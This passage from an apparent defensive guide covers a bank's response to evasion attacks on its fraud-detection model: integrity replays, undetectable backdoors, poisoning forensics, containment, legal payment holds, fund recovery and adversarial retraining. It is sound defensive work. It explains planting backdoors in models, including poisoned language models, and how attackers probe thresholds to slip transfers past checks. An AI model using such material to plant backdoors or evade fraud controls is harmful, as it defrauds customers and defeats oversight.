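D₀(sᵢ) = dᵢ

Here zᵢ, sᵢ and dᵢ are the logged feature values, score and decision, and Hᵢ is the customer's history as the system held it at the time. A₀ is the approved feature code, f₀ the approved model, and D₀ the approved thresholds and rules. The bank should allow for tiny rounding differences between computers.

If the first equation fails, the fault is probably in the feature code or a data feed. If the second fails, the bank was running a different model, or somebody changed the logs. If the third fails, the system did not apply the approved thresholds and rules. For example, the invented bank should have required a step-up check for a transfer with a logged score of 0.35, so an approval without one needs an explanation. In the invented case, all three equations hold for all 400 crafted transfers.

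The bank should also rescore a fixed reference set, a varied collection of transactions whose features and correct scores it stored with the approved release. The disputed transfers may all be of one kind, while an alteration might affect others. If an alteration changes the scores of a share s of transactions, a random reference set of n transactions will include at least one of them with probability:

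1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 10,000 reference transactions, the bank is almost certain to notice an alteration that affects one transaction in 1,000, but it has only about a 1% chance if the alteration affects one in a million.

#### Backdoors that no test finds

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a certain trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor and sells applicants the trigger that gets them approved, such as a change to the last digits of the amount requested.

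"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a company hired to train a model could add a backdoor to any model without detection by testers who can submit inputs but not examine the code. Without the secret key, these testers could not feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. For certain training methods, the paper proves that the backdoor is undetectable even to a tester who has the complete model and its training data.

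So a successful replay cannot rule out a backdoor, however large the reference set. The hash check would still catch a backdoor that an intruder added after release, but the model would pass both checks if the supplier added the backdoor before the bank approved and signed the model. This matters much more for a bank that buys its model than for one that trains its own under close control.

### Tracing the training data

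The NSA and its partners recommend hashing datasets, having each person who changes the data sign the new version, and recording changes in a ledger that allows additions but no edits. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. These records let an investigator confirm that the archived data are the data the model was trained on, and see who changed them.

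These measures don't detect poisoned training data that arrived through the normal payment system. A fraudulent payment that no customer reported enters the training data labelled as legitimate and with a valid hash.

Overall performance may not reveal poisoning either. According to NIST, poisoning that damages a model tends to show in its performance measures, but targeted poisoning changes the answers for only a few chosen inputs. Investigators can instead work backwards from the missed frauds to the training records that caused them, a technique called poison forensics. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) credits a 2022 study by Shan and colleagues with introducing this kind of recovery to AI security, where most earlier defences had tried to filter out poison or train models that withstood it.

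*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to keep every disputed transaction. If an attacker taught a model a hidden rule purely through labelled examples, an investigator can use the same training method to recover it. With full access to the model and as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used, the investigator can reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the model learned it. In tests on four language models, the investigator's success rose with the attacker's.

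This does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through the model itself or the random numbers used in training, not through labels. It offers the invented bank limited help, because the bank would not know whether its 400 disputed transfers were enough, and because Kaneko's method reconstructs a backdoor's rule without establishing whether a backdoor exists.

### Reviewing who had access

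The access review should cover everyone who could read the model, its settings or its data, even if they could not change them. Someone with read access could copy the model for a criminal, who could then test transfers on the copy as a white-box attacker. Copying would not alter anything at the bank, so every integrity check would still pass.

An unusually high success rate is a reason to look for such a leak. In the experiments by Carminati and colleagues, only the white-box attacker got every transfer past the random forest. 400 approvals without an alert would be suspicious if the invented bank used a similarly strong model, but would be little evidence of a leak if its model were weak.

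Investigators should compare the dates of unusual access, the first disputed transfer and any change in the model's behaviour. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter it before release. A second signature at release would help narrow down when a change happened.

### What passed checks mean

In a pure evasion attack, all the integrity checks pass. The bank ran the approved model with the approved settings, and the model worked as designed. The weakness was already in the model when the bank approved it. A valid signature does not rule out such a weakness, because signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness, as CoSAI notes.

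However, passed checks do not prove evasion, because the bank would also expect the model to pass them in cases of drift, ordinary missed frauds, a leak by an insider, or poisoning before the model's release. *Position* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) likewise treats a replaced model and a model trained on poisoned data as separate risks. It proposes that publishers sign their models and prove facts about the datasets used to train them.

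An invented calculation shows how much the checks add. Before making them, the bank considers these explanations for the losses:

| Explanation | Probability before the checks | Chance that the checks pass | Probability after they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 30% | 100% | 39% |
| Drift or ordinary misses | 40% | 100% | 52% |
| Poisoning before release | 5% | 100% | 7% |
| Altered model, settings or data feed | 25% | 5% | 2% |

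The checks nearly eliminate the last explanation, but they make evasion only slightly more likely, and it is still not the leading explanation. To determine whether evasion occurred, the bank needs evidence that distinguishes it from the other remaining explanations.

General drift is fairly easy to test for once some labels arrive. If the model still catches about 60% of the frauds unconnected to the disputed recipients and devices, general drift is unlikely to explain the losses.

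### Positive evidence of evasion

One sign of evasion is a group of missed frauds with scores just below a decision threshold. An attacker trying to steal as much as possible has a reason to raise the payment amounts until the scores almost reach the threshold. The right comparison is with other missed frauds rather than genuine payments, because missed frauds tend to score higher than genuine payments even when nobody is trying to fool the model.

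Suppose 15% of the invented bank's ordinary missed frauds score between 0.15 and 0.2, just under the threshold for approval without a step-up check. Of the first 20 disputed transfers, each from a different customer, 12 score in that range, compared with an expected three. If these were ordinary missed frauds with independent scores, the chance of 12 or more would be about 1 in 200,000. The bank could see this pattern long before all 80 victims had complained. Not seeing it would be only weak evidence against evasion, because a cautious attacker may stay well below the threshold, and one who sends fixed amounts may never approach it.

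Investigators can also change one detail of a disputed transfer at a time and rescore it. If a slightly larger amount or a different hour would have triggered a check, the attacker may have chosen that detail deliberately. But any transfer that scores 0.19 is likely to cross the 0.2 threshold after a small change, whether or not anyone crafted it, so this test partly repeats the evidence from the scores. The test is more informative when the same kind of detail matters every time. If each transfer passed only because of its timing, and the safe hours differed from customer to customer, coincidence would be unlikely.

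A series of earlier probes is stronger evidence because it can show the attacker learning. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) proposes comparing the features an attacker changed with the features that best explain the model's new prediction. A bank rarely knows what a crafted transaction looked like before the attacker adjusted it, but a declined attempt followed by an approved variant provides both versions. If the changed details are repeatedly the ones that lowered the fraud score, it is implausible that a customer was correcting a typing mistake.

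Such a trail can be easy to miss. NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and 1,000 attempts spread over ten days would be only 0.1% of the invented bank's transfers. Investigators should therefore search backwards from the devices, accounts and recipients in the disputed transfers. If the attacker tested on a surrogate model instead, the best evidence might be outside the bank, such as a copy of the surrogate that police find on a suspect's computer.

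## Stopping the losses

Containment means stopping further losses while the weakness is still in the model. A bank can begin before it knows whether the attack is evasion. In the invented case, the attacker takes €100,000 a day, so waiting for a full diagnosis is expensive. Containment measures differ in how much the bank must know about the attack and in how many honest customers they delay.

### The available measures

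| Measure | What it stops | How soon it works | Whom it inconveniences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on known recipients | Further payments to those accounts | Minutes | Few honest customers |
| Freeze on victims' accounts | Further theft from those customers | Minutes | The victims, who cannot pay their bills |
| Temporary rule on the attack's pattern | Matching transfers, whatever their score | Hours, including a test on past transfers | Honest customers whose payments match |
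| Step-up check | Thieves who cannot pass it | Minutes, if the check already exists | Everyone checked, briefly |
| Delay | Frauds that new evidence exposes during the wait | Minutes | Payers and recipients, for hours or days |
| Limit on attempts or amounts | Probing, and repeated theft from one account | Hours | Customers with several genuine payments to make |
| Lower decision threshold | Crafted transactions just below the old threshold | Minutes | Honest customers with middling scores |
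| Rules or human review instead of the model | Attacks that depend on the model | Hours or longer | Most customers, and the staff |

Several of these work together. A temporary rule selects the suspicious transfers, and the bank then decides whether to block, check or delay them.

Blocking known recipients is the most precise measure. If the attacker uses ten receiving accounts, blocking all ten stops the theft until the attacker finds new ones. Freezing the accounts of known victims does not protect customers whose accounts the attacker has not used yet.

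Transfer limits work only if they match how the attacker spreads the payments. The hypothetical attacker sends an average of one transfer every two days from each account, so a limit of one a day would stop few of them. A limit of €5,000 a week on transfers to new recipients would reduce the customer's loss from €12,500 to €5,000 if all five transfers from an account fell in the same week.

A fraudster who controls an account may try to raise such a limit. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes a planned EU rule under which a higher limit set online or by phone would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. Customers could shorten the delay, but that change would also be delayed.

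Replacing the model with human review is rarely practical. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, assume that an investigator at a hypothetical regional bank needs 15 minutes for each alert. At that rate, reviewing all 100,000 daily transfers at the invented bank would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour days. Relying on fixed rules alone makes sense if someone has altered the model, but it would let through many of the 60 ordinary frauds the model catches each day, so it is a poor response to evasion by a few dozen transfers.

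### A step-up check in the invented case

Suppose investigators have not found all the receiving accounts, but every disputed transfer was for more than €2,000 and went to a recipient the customer had never paid before. The bank could require a step-up check on all such transfers. The check would apply to 3,000 legitimate transfers and 40 crafted ones a day, so about 1.3% of the transfers checked would be fraudulent.

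That is far below the 30% precision of the bank's usual alerts, but a step-up check mostly takes the customer's time. Reviewing the same 3,040 transfers at 15 minutes each would require about 95 investigators a day.

The check would protect up to €100,000 a day. It would protect less if the attacker controls some victims' phones or has persuaded them to confirm the payments. The check is worth its cost if:

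N · c < F · r · v · (1 − k)

Here N is the number of honest transfers checked each day, and c is the average cost of checking one, including support calls and abandoned payments. F is the number of crafted transfers a day, r is the share of them that the check stops, v is their average amount, and k is the share of the money that the bank would otherwise have recovered.

If the check stops half the crafted transfers and the bank would have recovered 30% of the money, the right-hand side is 40 × 0.5 × €2,500 × 0.7, or €35,000 a day. The check is then worth running if each check on an honest transfer costs less than about €11.70. The formula leaves out the distress of the victims and any ordinary frauds that the check also stops, both of which favour the check.

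The bank can use the same formula to help decide when to end the rule. At €2 per check on an honest customer, the rule costs €6,000 a day and breaks even at about seven crafted transfers a day. The bank can estimate the current number of crafted transfers from failed and abandoned checks that investigators trace to fraud.

The check itself may be keeping the attacker away, so a week without suspicious transfers does not show that the attacker has gone. The bank should therefore set an end date when it introduces the rule, perhaps two weeks ahead, and extend it only on new evidence. It can end the rule sooner if blocking recipients works as well or a repaired model catches the pattern. After the rule ends, the bank should keep counting the matching transfers without checking them, so that it can restore the rule within hours. Without end dates, temporary rules accumulate, and 20 rules of this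 size could affect more than half of the bank's transfers.

### Why an earlier model or a lower threshold may not help

Restoring the previous version of the model, a standard response to faulty software, may do little against evasion, because transactions crafted to evade one model often evade others. Two successive versions of a bank's own model will usually have much more in common than the surrogate and target models that Carminati and colleagues tested.

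The bank can test this before switching by rescoring the disputed transfers with the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model would have stopped four of the 40 crafted transfers a day but catches only 55% of the 100 ordinary frauds, compared with 60% for the current model. Restoring it would stop four crafted transfers and let through five more ordinary frauds. It may stop fewer than four, since the attacker shaped those transfers against the current model and could adapt to the older one.

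Lowering the decision threshold would catch more fraud, but it would also flag many honest transfers that score just below the current threshold. In the earlier example, 12 of the first 20 disputed transfers scored between 0.15 and the current threshold of 0.2. If that share held throughout the attack, lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch 24 crafted transfers a day, along with about six ordinary frauds that the bank now misses. If 4% of honest transfers also scored in that range, the bank would check about 4,000 of them a day, and only 0.7% of the transfers it checked in that range would be fraudulent. The rule on large transfers to new recipients would catch more of the attack with fewer checks.

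A smaller change, such as from 0.2 to 0.19, would catch even fewer crafted transfers, and none if the attacker had left a wide margin. A lower threshold shrinks the set of transfers an attacker can use, which may force them to steal smaller amounts. But the attacker can adapt by aiming for a lower score, while honest customers face extra checks for as long as the new threshold stays in place.

### Legal powers to delay a payment

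A delay helps only if the bank learns something during it. The customer may answer a call, another victim may name the same recipient, or the recipient's bank may report a problem. Jagtiani and colleagues estimate that calling the payer on a number already on file adds about three minutes to a suspicious payment. At that rate, calls for the 3,040 matching transfers would take 152 hours a day, or the work of 19 people.

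In the UK, banks have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days since October 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons, and hold the payment no longer than the investigation requires. It must also cover interest and charges the customer directly incurs, such as a late-payment fee on a credit card, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The power is meant for payments that a fraudster has tricked the customer into sending, so it is less suited to attacks in which a thief logs in and pays.

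Suspending a suspicious transfer would become mandatory in some cases under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the sending bank to suspend a transfer when it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank lets such a transfer through, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank has to prove that it complied. Once investigators at the invented bank had recognised the attack's pattern, ignoring a new match could therefore be expensive for the bank.

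Banks would have less time than in the UK. The sending bank would generally have until the end of the next business day to reach the payer, after which it would have to decide using the information it had. For an instant transfer, it would have to give notice of a refusal within 10 seconds, which leaves no time for a phone call. According to an earlier drafting note from the Council of the EU, only the initial decision to suspend a payment would be automated, with further assessment to follow. A bank that suspends thousands of ordinary transfers a day would therefore need enough staff to assess them.

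Neither regime treats a payment as suspicious just because it is unusual. A 1.3% chance of fraud is also weak grounds for suspecting a particular transfer. A bank would probably need further evidence, such as a recipient already named in a complaint, before holding the payment.

The EU regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. According to the Portugal Brief, the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks would not have to comply before about autumn 2028.

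### What containment reveals to the attacker

An attacker can learn something about the defence from every visible block. Suppose the attacker finds that a €2,500 transfer to a new recipient now triggers a check, while a €1,000 transfer does not. Five more attempts, each halving the remaining range, would locate the €2,000 limit to within about €50. The attacker could then avoid the check by sending €1,950 at a time, and would need about 51 transfers a day instead of 40 to take the same amount.

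A rule based on amount may stop working within days because attackers can enter a smaller amount. A block on recipients takes more effort to get around, since attackers need new receiving accounts. The bank can use the amount rule for immediate protection while it looks for details that are harder to change, such as shared recipients or devices.

Varied responses make the rule harder to learn. The bank could, for example, set a different limit for each customer, so that an attacker who tests one account learns little about the next. But honest customers making identical payments would then get different treatment, which staff may struggle to explain. Checking only a random share of matching transfers is riskier. If the bank checked 70% of them, about 12 of the 40 crafted transfers each day, worth €30,000 in total, would avoid the check. It is safer to check every transfer above €2,000 and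 vary the limit only below that amount.

Delaying responses slows the attacker down. If every answer took four hours, the five attempts in the example would take 20 hours instead of a few minutes. However, an attacker with many accounts could run tests in parallel, and honest customers would also wait four hours for each answer.

The planned EU rules also limit how slow a bank can be, and they require it to give the payer specific reasons for refusing a transfer unless other law forbids this. If a thief is logged in as the customer, a message in the banking app may reach the thief, so it is safer to call or message contact details that the bank verified earlier. The bank could probably explain that it suspects someone else is using the account, without disclosing the score or the limit.

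Some British firms raised a related worry with the Financial Conduct Authority, fearing that having to notify payment-initiation services, which send payments on a customer's behalf, could tip off the customer during an investigation. The final guidance did not impose that duty. It also explains that a bank need not share its concerns with the payer if its enquiries lead it to suspect them.

### Recovering money already sent

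Once a bank has received a payment order, the customer usually cannot cancel it. The sending bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money (a recall), but the request may come too late. Under the planned EU rules, the receiving bank could return a suspicious payment instead of crediting the recipient, and would have to do so if the evidence of fraud were "clear and incontrovertible". With an instant transfer, it would have only seconds to decide.

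The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a recovery process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim asks their bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the case meets the criteria, a specialist team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. In domestic cases, the team can also ask other banks to freeze money that has already been transferred to them.

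In 2025, the team started this process in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States. From the two sets of figures, the rate for international transfers works out to about 52%. These percentages measure money frozen, and victims may still have to wait for its return.

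They are also a poor guide to fraud in general. *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* (Morris) reports a total of 1,008,597 complaints that year, so the process covered about 0.4% of them. The average case involved almost $300,000, compared with €12,500 per customer in the invented attack. Many small transfers mean more accounts to trace, and the FBI reports that account takeovers can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks.

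Only 22% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023, according to an Association for Financial Professionals survey cited by Jagtiani and colleagues. Jagtiani and colleagues attribute the drop to the speed of AI-enabled attacks, but the figures alone do not establish the cause.

Freezing a receiving account can also protect later victims. In March 2025, the FBI's team had a bank freeze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. The account's owner was also a fraud victim. Criminals had told the owner to forward $1 million to Hong Kong, so a bank should not assume that everyone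 who receives stolen money is one of the criminals.

If stolen money in the invented case stays in the receiving accounts for three days, a freeze at the end of day ten saves the last three days' transfers, or €300,000 of the €1,000,000 stolen. A freeze at the end of day four also saves €300,000, but only €400,000 has been stolen by then. If the criminals move the money within minutes, even a quick freeze recovers little, so the bank has to stop the transfers before they leave.

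The bank usually carries the loss while it tries to recover the money. *Payment services* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a Polish customer who entered her login details on a fake bank website and lost about €700. The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can seek the money from the customer afterwards, but it has to prove the negligence. It can withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities.

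Customers can bear much of the cost of payment fraud, probably because many losses come from payments they authorised themselves. In Ireland, they bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

### Whether speed matters more than accuracy

Jagtiani and colleagues argue in an article for the Philadelphia Fed that slow response has replaced inaccurate models as the main weakness in fraud prevention. The views are their own, not the Fed's. They write that traditional wire fraud usually took two or three days, while fraud using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) often takes under 90 minutes. They recommend slowing risky payments to give people time to intervene, and cutting the time from alert to decision from hours to under 15 minutes.

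The evidence cited from the UK is suggestive at best. Banks there invested in ways to interrupt suspicious payments, and the number of authorised payment frauds fell by 20% in 2024. But losses fell by only 2%, so the average loss per case rose by about 22%. There is also no comparison with banks that did not invest.

The argument applies only partly to evasion, because a crafted transaction that raises no alert gives staff nothing to respond to. A 15-minute decision time would have saved the invented bank no money until it found another sign of the attack, though speed matters a great deal after that. A model that caught more ordinary fraud might still miss every crafted transfer.

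Jagtiani and colleagues' most useful suggestion against evasion is to delay payments when models disagree. The invented bank's silent second model flags 80 transfers a day that the live model approves, including 20 of the 40 crafted ones. Calling all 80 customers before releasing the money would take about four hours of staff time and could protect up to €50,000 a day. If the second model flagged only 5% of the crafted transfers, the calls would protect at most €5,000 a day.

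## Repairing the model after an attack

Blocks and temporary rules can stop an attack, but the fraud model still gives low scores to the same kind of transfer. The usual repair is to retrain the model on data that includes the attack. A bank can also add simulated attacks to the training data, or adjust the weights and rules around the model between retrainings. Most of these repairs lead to more false alarms or more missed ordinary fraud, and retraining on the wrong labels can make the model worse.

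### Correcting the data first

If the bank retrains its model while crafted transfers are still recorded as legitimate, the new model learns to approve more transfers like them.

Suppose 1,000 genuine transfers at the invented bank closely resembled the 400 crafted ones. With correct labels, 400 of these 1,400 transfers, or 29%, are labelled as fraud. A model whose scores are accurate probabilities would score such transfers at about 0.29, above the bank's 0.2 threshold for a step-up check. If the bank retrains when customers have reported only half of the crafted transfers, only 14% of the 1,400 are labelled as fraud, and the new model approves all such transfers without a check.

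Before retraining, investigators should check other transfers that share recipients or devices with the confirmed frauds, and correct any wrong labels. They can leave out transfers whose labels they cannot determine. But the bank should not add new frauds immediately while holding back all recent genuine transfers until their labels are certain, because the newest training data would then be almost entirely fraudulent and the model would overestimate the risk of current payments.

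Crafted transfers also distort the transaction histories that the bank uses to compute aggregated features. Suppose a victim normally makes 18 transfers a month, averaging €300. Five crafted transfers of €2,500 raise the average to €778, so the next €2,500 transfer is about three times the average instead of about eight. The bank has to remove confirmed frauds from these histories in the live system as well as in the training data.

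### Attacks that exploit retraining

An attacker can exploit retraining by starting with small frauds and raising the amounts as the model comes to accept them. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated this attack using real bank transfers and mostly synthetic frauds. Each simulation covered two months and 30 victims, and the bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks.

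With retraining every two weeks, a black-box attacker took between €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the model and on how quickly the amounts rose. The takings grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. A white-box attacker took up to €1.03 million.

It is unclear how much of this growth came from retraining, because the attacker raised the amounts by design and the study did not test a bank that kept the crafted transfers out of its training data. An attacker with limited knowledge got only about 1 to 2.5 crafted transfers into every 10,000 transactions. Some of the growth may have come from the victims' distorted histories. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference overall, although it nearly doubled the amount the white-box attacker stole when the model was a neural network.

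### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by showing it simulated ones with the correct label. For a fraud model, the steps are:

1. Take a sample of known frauds from the training data.
2. Search for changes that a criminal could make to each one and that lower its score.
3. Recompute the aggregated features, and discard or repair any transaction that is not feasible.
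4. Add the results to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrain.
5. Attack the new model, and repeat the process until its performance under attack stops improving.
6. Test the final model on attacks that the training did not use.

The fifth step is necessary because retraining moves the model's weak spots, so transactions that evaded the old model provide little evidence of what would evade the new one.

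#### Carrying changes through to aggregated features

Melo, Bravo and colleagues at Feedzai developed a version of this method that concentrates on the third step (*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, 2023). The search changes only raw details, and the program then updates the features that depend on them. For example, if a card's payments over the past hour total €1,200, including the current payment of €100, cutting that payment to €50 reduces the total to €1,150.

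Recomputing every total exactly whenever the search changes a payment's time would be slow, so the researchers trained separate models to estimate the new values. They dropped the features that these models estimated badly, without significantly reducing the fraud model's performance.

Each change had a cost based on interviews with fraud experts, on a scale where all possible changes together cost 100. Disguising the network connection cost 3, changing the amount cost up to 26, and switching to a completely different card cost 49. An attacker with a budget of 30 could therefore adjust a payment but not change cards.

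Melo and colleagues used 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and held back the last six weeks for testing. They measured how well each model caught fraud while flagging at most 1% of genuine payments. Adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing. On unaltered payments, the adversarially trained models did 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one.

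Adversarial training could cost the invented bank more than it saves. If the bank's recall fell by the same proportion, it would miss two to four more ordinary frauds a day. At the European average of €2,155 per fraudulent transfer, this would cost about €1.9 million to €3.3 million a year, compared with €1 million for the whole attack. The bank could instead run the adversarially trained model as its silent second model, although the study did not test that arrangement.

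Some test attacks had larger or smaller budgets than the training attacks. A model trained on small changes resisted small attacks better than models trained on large changes, so stronger training attacks are not always better. However, training and testing used the same kinds of change. The search also altered payments one at a time, so it did not simulate a sequence like the five transfers from each customer in the invented case.

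### Comparing the defences

Zeng and colleagues tested defences against their white-box attack, which was restricted to valid records and editable fields. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack. The first three columns of scores are for the neural network, and the last is for the ensemble that averages three kinds of model.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
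|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (Lending Club) | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online card payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

On the loan data, adversarial training raised the network's score under attack to about 0.308, the score of the undefended network when it was not attacked. The gains on card payments were smaller, and the gain on IEEE-CIS was close to the variation between runs. The comparison covers only attacked data, so it does not show how the training affected performance in normal use.

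Clipping replaces any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average with the nearest value inside that range. The attack made only small changes, so clipping had little to correct. Clipping lowered the scores on both card datasets, perhaps because extreme values are useful signs of fraud.

The ensemble's score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is no better than a random ranking. Zeng and colleagues do not explain why it did so much worse than the neural network, but the result shows that a mixture of models is not always safer. On the anonymised European card payments, the ensemble did best, with 0.794, and adversarial training did not help. That test included very few frauds, so it is weak evidence.

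Adversarial training had an advantage in these tests because it used the same attack method as the evaluation, with changes of the same size. Paladini and colleagues tested a less favourable case. They trained a neural network on attacks generated by a standard method for attacking image classifiers, then tested it on their own crafted transfers. The image method makes small changes directly to the features, while they crafted the transfers by choosing realistic amounts and times. The black-box attacker took 13% more than from an ordinary network, and the white-box attacker took 6% less.

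Removing outliers from the training data did not help consistently either, because the crafted transfers resembled the customers' normal payments.

#### Artificial frauds made from genuine transfers

A third defence by Paladini and colleagues worked much better. They took genuine transfers, kept the amount and time, and changed details such as the beneficiary and the connection. This imitates an attacker who copies a customer's habits but has to send the money to a different account. When the current model approved one of these artificial frauds, they added it to the training data, labelled as fraud.

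The table shows the average amount stolen per simulation, in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks.

| Fraud model | Black-box attacker, no defence | Black-box, with artificial frauds | White-box attacker, no defence | White-box, with artificial frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
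| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

The benefit depended heavily on the model. XGBoost almost completely stopped the black-box attacker, while the active-learning model barely improved on average and lost 32% more in one setting.

The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%. The invented bank has 140 false alarms a day at its higher threshold, so the same increase would add 19 to 116 a day.

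The defence mainly stopped first attempts. Once an attacker got a transfer through, later and larger ones were harder to catch. The defence also assumes that the training data contain no crafted transfers, so a bank that has just been attacked would have to correct its labels before using it. The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, which probably favoured the defence.

### Adjusting the system between retrainings

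#### Reweighting fraud indicators

Some systems adapt continuously instead of waiting for a new model. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe one that Amazon uses on customer orders. It combines the scores of several fraud indicators into one, and changes their weights whenever a label arrives:

new weights = old weights + a · K · (z − y)

Here z is 1 if the order proved fraudulent and 0 if it was legitimate, and y is the score the system gave it. K, calculated using a statistical method called a Kalman filter, determines how far each weight moves, with less certain weights moving further. The factor a can make recent orders count for more. If an order that scored 0.1 proves fraudulent, z − y is 0.9, and the indicators that had marked it as risky gain weight.

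Orders near the decision threshold also get more weight. An order at distance D from the threshold has importance βe^(−αD), where Amazon can adjust α and β. Butler and colleagues reason that fraudsters who probe a system tend to settle just below its threshold. This weighting could backfire when labels are wrong, because an unreported fraud just below the threshold would be treated as an honest order and weighted heavily.

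The published evaluation of FraudFox is limited. A chart shows lower losses after Amazon introduced it in part of its fraud system, but the paper gives no amounts. In an artificial test with two indicators, one was nearly perfect and the other nearly random, and then they swapped roles. After the swap, a system with fixed weights kept making errors, while FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it gave recent data more weight. Reweighting can't help against a crafted transaction that every indicator scores as safe.

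#### Learning rules from confirmed errors

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tests a system on payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In this system, a large language model compares each payment with the customer's recent history and rates its risk from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 blocks the payment. Rules can then change borderline decisions by blocking a payment rated 3 or releasing one rated 4. The paper's views are the researchers' own, not Coinbase's.

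Each week, a language model generates candidate conditions for new rules from confirmed errors. A conventional program combines the conditions and tests the resulting rules on labelled payments. It accepts a blocking rule only if a conservative estimate of the rule's precision is at least 1.15 times that of the original decisions. It also rechecks old rules and can retire them.

The researchers replayed nine weeks of data containing 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent, and withheld each week's labels for two weeks. Adding the rules raised the system's recall by 7.3 percentage points and the share of fraudulent money it stopped by 19.3 points. The share of payments it blocked barely changed, from 5.97% to 6.08%.

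Most of that gain came from rules the system had built on earlier data before the replay began. Compared with keeping those rules fixed, updating them weekly raised recall by only 0.5 points and the share of fraudulent money caught by 4.3 points.

SR-Fraud's advantage over a conventional model was also uncertain. Tan and colleagues compared it with CatBoost, a decision-tree model they retrained monthly. SR-Fraud's recall was 8.1 points higher, but it also blocked more payments. When both models blocked the same number, the lead fell to 3.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

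In the eighth week, a burst of 206 frauds hit the platform. The language model alone caught 38 percentage points more of them than a CatBoost model that was never retrained, and adding the rules raised the lead to 42 points. None of the rules were based on the burst, because its labels arrived only after the replay ended. With the same two-week labelling delay, the hypothetical ten-day attack would be over before the system could learn from it, so the bank would still need temporary rules.

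### Tests before release

A repaired model should pass several tests before it replaces the old one.

| Test | Reason to reject or revise the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud from a later period with settled labels | It misses more fraud than the bank is willing to accept |
| Crafted transfers kept out of the training data | It recognises only the accounts it has already seen |
| New attacks designed against the repaired model | A small change gets the money through again |
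| False alarms by customer group | It repeatedly stops honest customers with unusual habits |
| Simulated future retraining | Losses grow when some crafted transfers keep the wrong label |
| Silent operation beside the live model | It is too slow, or its scores differ from those in testing |

For the ordinary-fraud test, both models should flag the same number of transfers, since a model can catch more fraud by flagging more. The test also needs enough frauds to reveal a small fall in recall. With 100 frauds, recall varies by about five percentage points by chance, so a fall from 60% to 57% could easily go unnoticed. With 3,000 frauds, which the invented bank sees in a month, the variation is about 0.9 points.

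The bank should split the crafted transfers into training and test sets by recipient. If the attacker used ten receiving accounts, the bank could train on transfers to seven of them and test on the roughly 120 transfers to the other three. A random split would put every recipient in both sets, and the model could pass the test by memorising the accounts.

New attacks should include some generated with a search method not used in training, and some that are sequences of transfers from one customer. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting PR-AUC with and without an attack, the share of altered records that are valid, and the number and share of changed predictions that come from valid records. A bank should also report the money taken and the share of victims whose accounts raised an alert.

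To simulate future retraining, the bank can leave some of the new crafted transfers labelled as legitimate, retrain, and attack again with larger amounts. If losses rise much faster than with correct labels, the bank needs better label checks before it retrains automatically.

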